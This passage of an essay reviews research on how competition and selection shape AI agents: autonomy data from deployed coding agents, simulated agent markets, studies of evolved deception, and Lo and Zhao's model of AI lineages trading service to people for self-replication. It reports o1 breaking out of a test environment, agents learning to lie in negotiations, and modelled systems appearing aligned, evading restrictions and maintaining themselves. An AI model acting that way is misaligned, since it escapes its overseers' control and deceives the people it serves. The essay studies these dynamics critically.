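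Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose what to learn from. For example, a medical trial that adapts as results come in can yield more information from the same number of patients than one with a fixed plan. He adds that an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always refrain from acting. But his argument relies on a very broad sense of "action". He includes a network's selection of which parts of an image to process in detail, which doesn't let it send emails or spend money. He also has to assume that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. And language models get much of their knowledge from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action.

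Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many copies failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the competitive pressure to persist. Errors can be very expensive. In 2012 a faulty program lost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and a rival took over the firm the following year.

Whether a buyer gains by removing the supervisor depends on the stakes. Checking an action pays if

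cost of the check < chance of harm × damage × share of harmful actions the check catches.

Suppose someone who earns $60 an hour spends ten seconds checking each of an agent's actions, so each check costs about 17 cents. One action in 10,000 does harm, and the checker catches half of these. If the damage is $500, each check saves 2.5 cents on average, which is less than it costs. If the damage is $50,000, each check saves $2.50. But if the checker gets tired and catches only 1% of harmful actions, the saving falls to 5 cents and checking is no longer worth the cost, even though the agent is as dangerous as before.

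The programmer Simon Willison thinks this fatigue is real, and prefers automatic safeguards to asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He still worries about agents deleting the wrong files, but he worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads.

Selection for effectiveness might also increase autonomy as a correlated trait. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies build agents because their users want them, and that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its engineers want that. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix a faulty test. This one incident shows that a model can take such initiative, but not that effectiveness and drive usually increase together.

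### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the best data on deployed agents, from late 2025 and early 2026. It analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to monitor the agent as it works and step in when there is a problem, rather than check each step in advance.

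Automatic approval may have risen partly because people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom stop using the product before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic also notes that some users may just be replacing a default setting that never suited them.

The longest turns also became longer between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout.

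When Anthropic's own staff used the agent, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

Most use of agents still involved some supervision. Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built, such as running a command or sending a message. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, where approving every step is least practical. A Claude model classified the actions and could not see any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

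The developer can also select for less autonomy. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026 reports that the share of projects on the software site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. Agents are therefore spreading quickly, but this figure does not measure how independently they work. These figures are consistent with Gwern's prediction but do not test it, because none compares more and less autonomous products competing for the same customers.

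### A market of twenty arithmetic agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up a competition among agents. Each run had 20 agents, all using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that the model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers and subtracting the results.

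Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fines but charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word) the agent wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace each one, the program picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Sonnet rewrite the parent's prompt with some variation.

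The prompts therefore met Lewontin's conditions. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and the researchers never told them about the payment rule or the possibility of bankruptcy. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the rule either, so neither it nor the agents could have planned a response to the market.

The payments put strong pressure on the first agents. In the market with fines, an agent that is right with probability a gains an average of 100 − 500(1 − a) per round, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. The first agents were right 37% of the time, so they lost an average of 215 per round, enough to bankrupt a typical agent in about five rounds. In the token market, agents broke even at 100 tokens per answer, and the first ones used about 309.

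The researchers ran each market ten times, along with a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market rewarded wrong answers no more than right ones. Sonnet needs to write out intermediate steps to multiply large numbers reliably, so prompts that told it to be a "silent calculator" and show no working saved tokens but ruined its accuracy. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model rather than from the markets.

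In the neutral condition, the program removed two agents at random in each round and picked parents at random from the whole population. Performance had no effect on copying, so the expected selection term in the Price equation was zero and any consistent change had to come from transmission. Accuracy still rose by 29 points. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but ten runs could easily be too few to detect a real effect. If the rise was real, it may have occurred because Sonnet tends to make prompts more thorough whenever it rewrites them.

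That possibility weakens the result from the market with fines, because up to half of the 57-point gain might have happened without selection. The share was probably smaller, since the neutral populations replaced agents nearly three times as fast and so went through more rewriting. The same possibility strengthens the token-market result, because selection there had to overcome any such tendency. Final accuracy was 10%, compared with 67% in the neutral condition. The family trees also show that selection was strong. All the final agents descended from one founder in eight of the ten token-market runs and in none of the neutral runs.

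The token market had no customers who checked the answers. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor agents to do badly where buyers verify the work, but note that in some fields buyers can't or don't. They used only one language model and adjusted the mutation instruction, the population size and the number of rounds after a pilot. They describe the design as similar to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic score. The experiment was a form of breeding because the researchers made the rules, as they do in most systems that evolve prompts.

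The experiment did not measure autonomy, since every agent had one kind of task and one tool, for submitting its answer. But the result suggests how competition might reduce autonomy. An agent uses tokens to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes, so a market that charges for tokens without rewarding good results could select against all three. A similar experiment with longer tasks could test this.

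### Cooperation, approval and deception

Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game where players can give resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Under the same selection rule, cooperation increased with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. Vallinder and Hughes had no neutral condition for comparison, and acknowledged that a bias in how new agents write strategies might explain the changes.

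Pilgrim and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Batu El and James Zou trained models to compete for an audience's approval. The models' harmful behaviour increased as well. This change came from training rather than from replacing unsuccessful agents, so it is closer to the wider misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code than to the token market.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each had an AI assistant. Each user could choose among three language models and two attitudes, collective or selfish. The models had already written strategies for each attitude and translated them into short programs, which played the games. In each generation, every user played at least four games and then compared earnings with another random user. The chance of copying the other user's model and attitude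 was 50% if the two had earned the same, and rose to at most 73% if the other had earned more.

In the first of the three games, each player either keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all the players. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with two units instead of one. But a contributor gets back only half of their own unit in a group of 4, and about 3% of it in a group of 64. In the second game, a group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. In the third, players harvest a resource that regrows unless they take too much.

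After 2,000 generations, the populations had settled as follows, where 0% is the worst possible total payoff and 100% the best:

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Payoff, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Payoff, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

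Group size probably matters because a random group of four will sometimes consist entirely of collective users. Such a group earns a lot, and other users then copy its members. A random group of 64 nearly always has about the same mix as the whole population, so groups differ little and selfish members do best within each one. Selection among groups of cells or insects also depends on differences between the groups.

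Willis and colleagues treat these results as a guide to risks, not as forecasts. Real users choose assistants for reasons besides payoff, such as brand loyalty or the trouble of switching. The assistants also could not communicate or recognise one another, which removed the usual ways of rewarding cooperation. All 512 assistants ran without supervision, so selection could favour selfish instructions over collective ones but could not favour more autonomous assistants over less autonomous ones.

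*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses "evolution" to mean individual agents learning from experience, rather than a population changing through selection. In the experiment, each agent bid for a contract, read the record of the session, including what its rival said, then drew a lesson and rewrote its own instructions. Each agent did this only once, and the researchers did not remove losing agents or copy winning ones.

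The revisions made agents much more successful. When the instructions contained nothing about deception, GPT-5 won 6% of contracts before its revision and 48% afterwards. The share of its conversational turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. But GPT-5 had made at least one false claim in 94% of sessions before the revision, so competition did not make an honest agent deceptive.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means that a population using it can resist invasion by rare users of another strategy. They did not test this. Agents steered towards honesty could also win, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under that guidance. However, these agents were only partly honest. Compared with versions revised without guidance, Gemini and Kimi K2 made false claims in fewer turns but averaged more distinct false claims per session, at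 over five rather than about four. The study gives better evidence that deceptive strategies transfer well to new situations. After one revision aimed at deception, Gemini and Qwen won every contract in nine new scenarios, while Qwen's honesty-guided version won 67%.

### Shared risks and mixed behaviour

The researchers paid for and ran every agent in these experiments, so none of the agents had to keep itself going. The economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao have instead studied self-maintenance with a mathematical model, which builds on the fact that copies of one AI system can all fail together.

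*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a simple example in which the environment rewards agents for completing a task in 80% of generations and for following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Within each generation, the environment rewards the same action in every copy, so the copies that chose it reproduce and the others leave no offspring.

An individual copy does best by always choosing the task. But a lineage whose members all do so dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. If a fraction f of its members choose the task and each successful copy leaves two successors, the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation is

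2 × f^0.8 × (1 − f)^0.2.

This is about 1.05 when f is 95% and peaks at about 1.21 when f is 80%. The lineage grows fastest when its members split in the same proportions as the rewards, even though each member then succeeds only 68% of the time. Biologists call this bet-hedging.

### Lo and Zhao's model

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, apply this reasoning to AI systems that can help people or spend everything on making more copies. Their main terms are:

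- An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a set of instances with the same inherited policy, such as a family of models.
- A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting between about three months and a year.
- A shock is a failure that hits every instance at once, such as a fault in shared infrastructure. It happens with probability p in each generation.
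- An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people. A self-directed one spends everything on replication. "Aligned" here describes this behaviour only, whatever the system's intentions.
- Self-restoration, h_A, is the average number of instances that each instance leaves after a shock without human help.
- Human restoration, h_H, is the number that people add for each instance they choose to help.
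- Targeting accuracy, s, is the chance that people help an aligned instance. They help a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

Take first the case where people target perfectly and give nothing in normal times. If each self-directed instance leaves m successors in a normal generation, the averages are:

| | After a shock | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned instance | h_A + h_H | m(1 − c) |
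| Self-directed instance | h_A | m |

Serving people slows growth in normal times but works like insurance. If a fraction f of a lineage is aligned, its average logarithmic growth per generation is

p log(h_A + f h_H) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − fc)).

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the fraction that maximises growth:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H).

f* is 0 if the right-hand side is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term grows as shocks become more common or service requires fewer resources. The second term reduces the benefit of human help as the lineage gets better at restoring itself.

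With a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, f* is 0.2 − 0.98(h_A/h_H). A lineage that depends entirely on people grows fastest with 20% of its instances aligned. Once self-restoration reaches about 20% of human restoration capacity, selection favours having no aligned instances. The lineage would still recover much better with human help, but the benefit would no longer exceed the cost of earning that help.

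Imperfect targeting lowers the fraction further, because some self-directed instances get the help for free. If r = 2s − 1, the formula becomes

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r.

For the same shock probability and cost, the fraction of aligned instances that selection favours is:

| Self-restoration as a share of human restoration | 100% accurate targeting | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
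| 0 | 20% | 14.6% | 7.8% |
| 0.05 | 15.1% | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.10 | 10.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

Below about 85.5% accuracy, selection favours no alignment even in a lineage that cannot restore itself at all. Depending on people is therefore not enough to make an AI lineage serve them. If people rescue helpful and unhelpful systems alike, a system gains no advantage over its rivals by serving them.

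### When self-restoration replaces service

So far the lineage's capacity for self-restoration has been fixed. Lo and Zhao next let it invest in that capacity, for example by paying for its own backups. Each unit of resources it diverts from replication buys ζ units of self-restoration. The same unit spent on service earns rh_H/c units of human restoration, so selection favours investment if

ζ > rh_H/c.

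With perfect targeting, h_H = 1 and c = 0.10, the threshold is 10. When shocks have a probability of 0.02, a lineage below the threshold spends 2% of its resources on service and nothing on backups, and a lineage above it does the reverse. Selection favours a mixture only when the two are exactly equally productive, so a small improvement in backup technology can end the service abruptly. At 95% targeting accuracy the threshold falls to 9, so a smaller improvement is enough to cause the switch.

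This is selection for self-maintenance, but only where maintaining oneself takes fewer resources than earning help. Under the same equations, selection can favour neither. If people restored half of all instances regardless of what the instances did, a lineage would gain nothing from service, and with these figures it would gain from backups only if ζ exceeded 24.5. Below that value, the fastest-growing lineage would neither serve people nor maintain itself, much as *Sacculina* has no gut because it gets its food from the crab.

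Human help can also lose its influence as AI systems multiply. Suppose people can restore only a fixed total number of instances, so the help available per instance falls as the population grows. If self-restoration is 5% of human restoration when there are 1,000 instances, it is 10% when there are 2,000, even though the technology has not changed. Once there are more than about 4,080 instances, selection favours zero alignment. If the lineage can keep growing without human help, it eventually stays above that size permanently. Otherwise, shocks may reduce the population enough to make alignment worthwhile again.

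People may also stop targeting, because checking which systems have been helpful takes effort and everyone may benefit from the service that such checks encourage, whether or not they check. Lo and Zhao model this as competition between people who target and people who help at random. With the figures above, at least 71% of people would have to target, even if they did so perfectly, before selection favoured any alignment. If people who don't target get all the same benefits, targeting dies out in the model.

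A lineage may keep some alignment but not enough to prevent human extinction. In Lo and Zhao's model of human population growth, aligned instances help people and self-directed ones harm them. If the AI population can grow on its own, the human population can fall to zero even while selection still favours some service to people. If AI lineages cannot restore themselves, a decline in the human population also weakens the AI population, and Lo and Zhao show that the AI population then cannot drive people to extinction.

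### The assumptions behind the result

No one has observed the process this model describes. Lo and Zhao's probability of 0.02 and cost of 0.10 are illustrative, not estimates from real AI systems.

The threshold of 0.20 also assumes that people only help after shocks. In the full model, people can also reward aligned instances in normal times. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's normal yield, selection favours complete alignment whenever rB is at least c. With 90% accurate targeting and a cost of 0.10, a reward of 12.5% is enough, however well the lineage can restore itself. This matters a great deal when applying the model to commercial AI, because customers pay for services every day, not just after disasters. The model's warning therefore applies to services that nobody pays for, or that buyers cannot distinguish from something less useful.

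The model also assumes that each instance of a lineage acts independently, so some can serve people while others replicate. Copies of one model may behave much more alike. If every instance had to take the same action in each generation, mixing the two actions would not protect the lineage. With perfect targeting and the same figures, a fully aligned lineage would then outgrow a fully self-directed one only if self-restoration were below about 0.006 of human restoration, instead of 0.20. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that independence is only an approximation when several instances act together.

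Selection of this kind would also be slow. At a probability of 0.02, a shock happens once in 50 generations on average, or once every 12 to 50 years if a generation lasts three months to a year. Lo and Zhao checked their result on investment by simulating 100,000 generations, which would take 25,000 years even with three-month generations. Developers redesign their systems far more often than shocks would occur. The treatment of people is even less realistic, because it assumes that targeting is a heritable trait that spreads through births. In practice, companies and governments decide which systems to restore, and they can change their rules within months.

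People's control is also limited in Lo and Zhao's model, where they can restrict systems they judge to be self-directed, but their judgement is imperfect. Penalties that are too weak do not change behaviour, while very strong ones can make appearing aligned or evading the restrictions more advantageous than complying. If people later lift the restrictions without rewarding service in some other way, the alignment that the restrictions produced gradually disappears.
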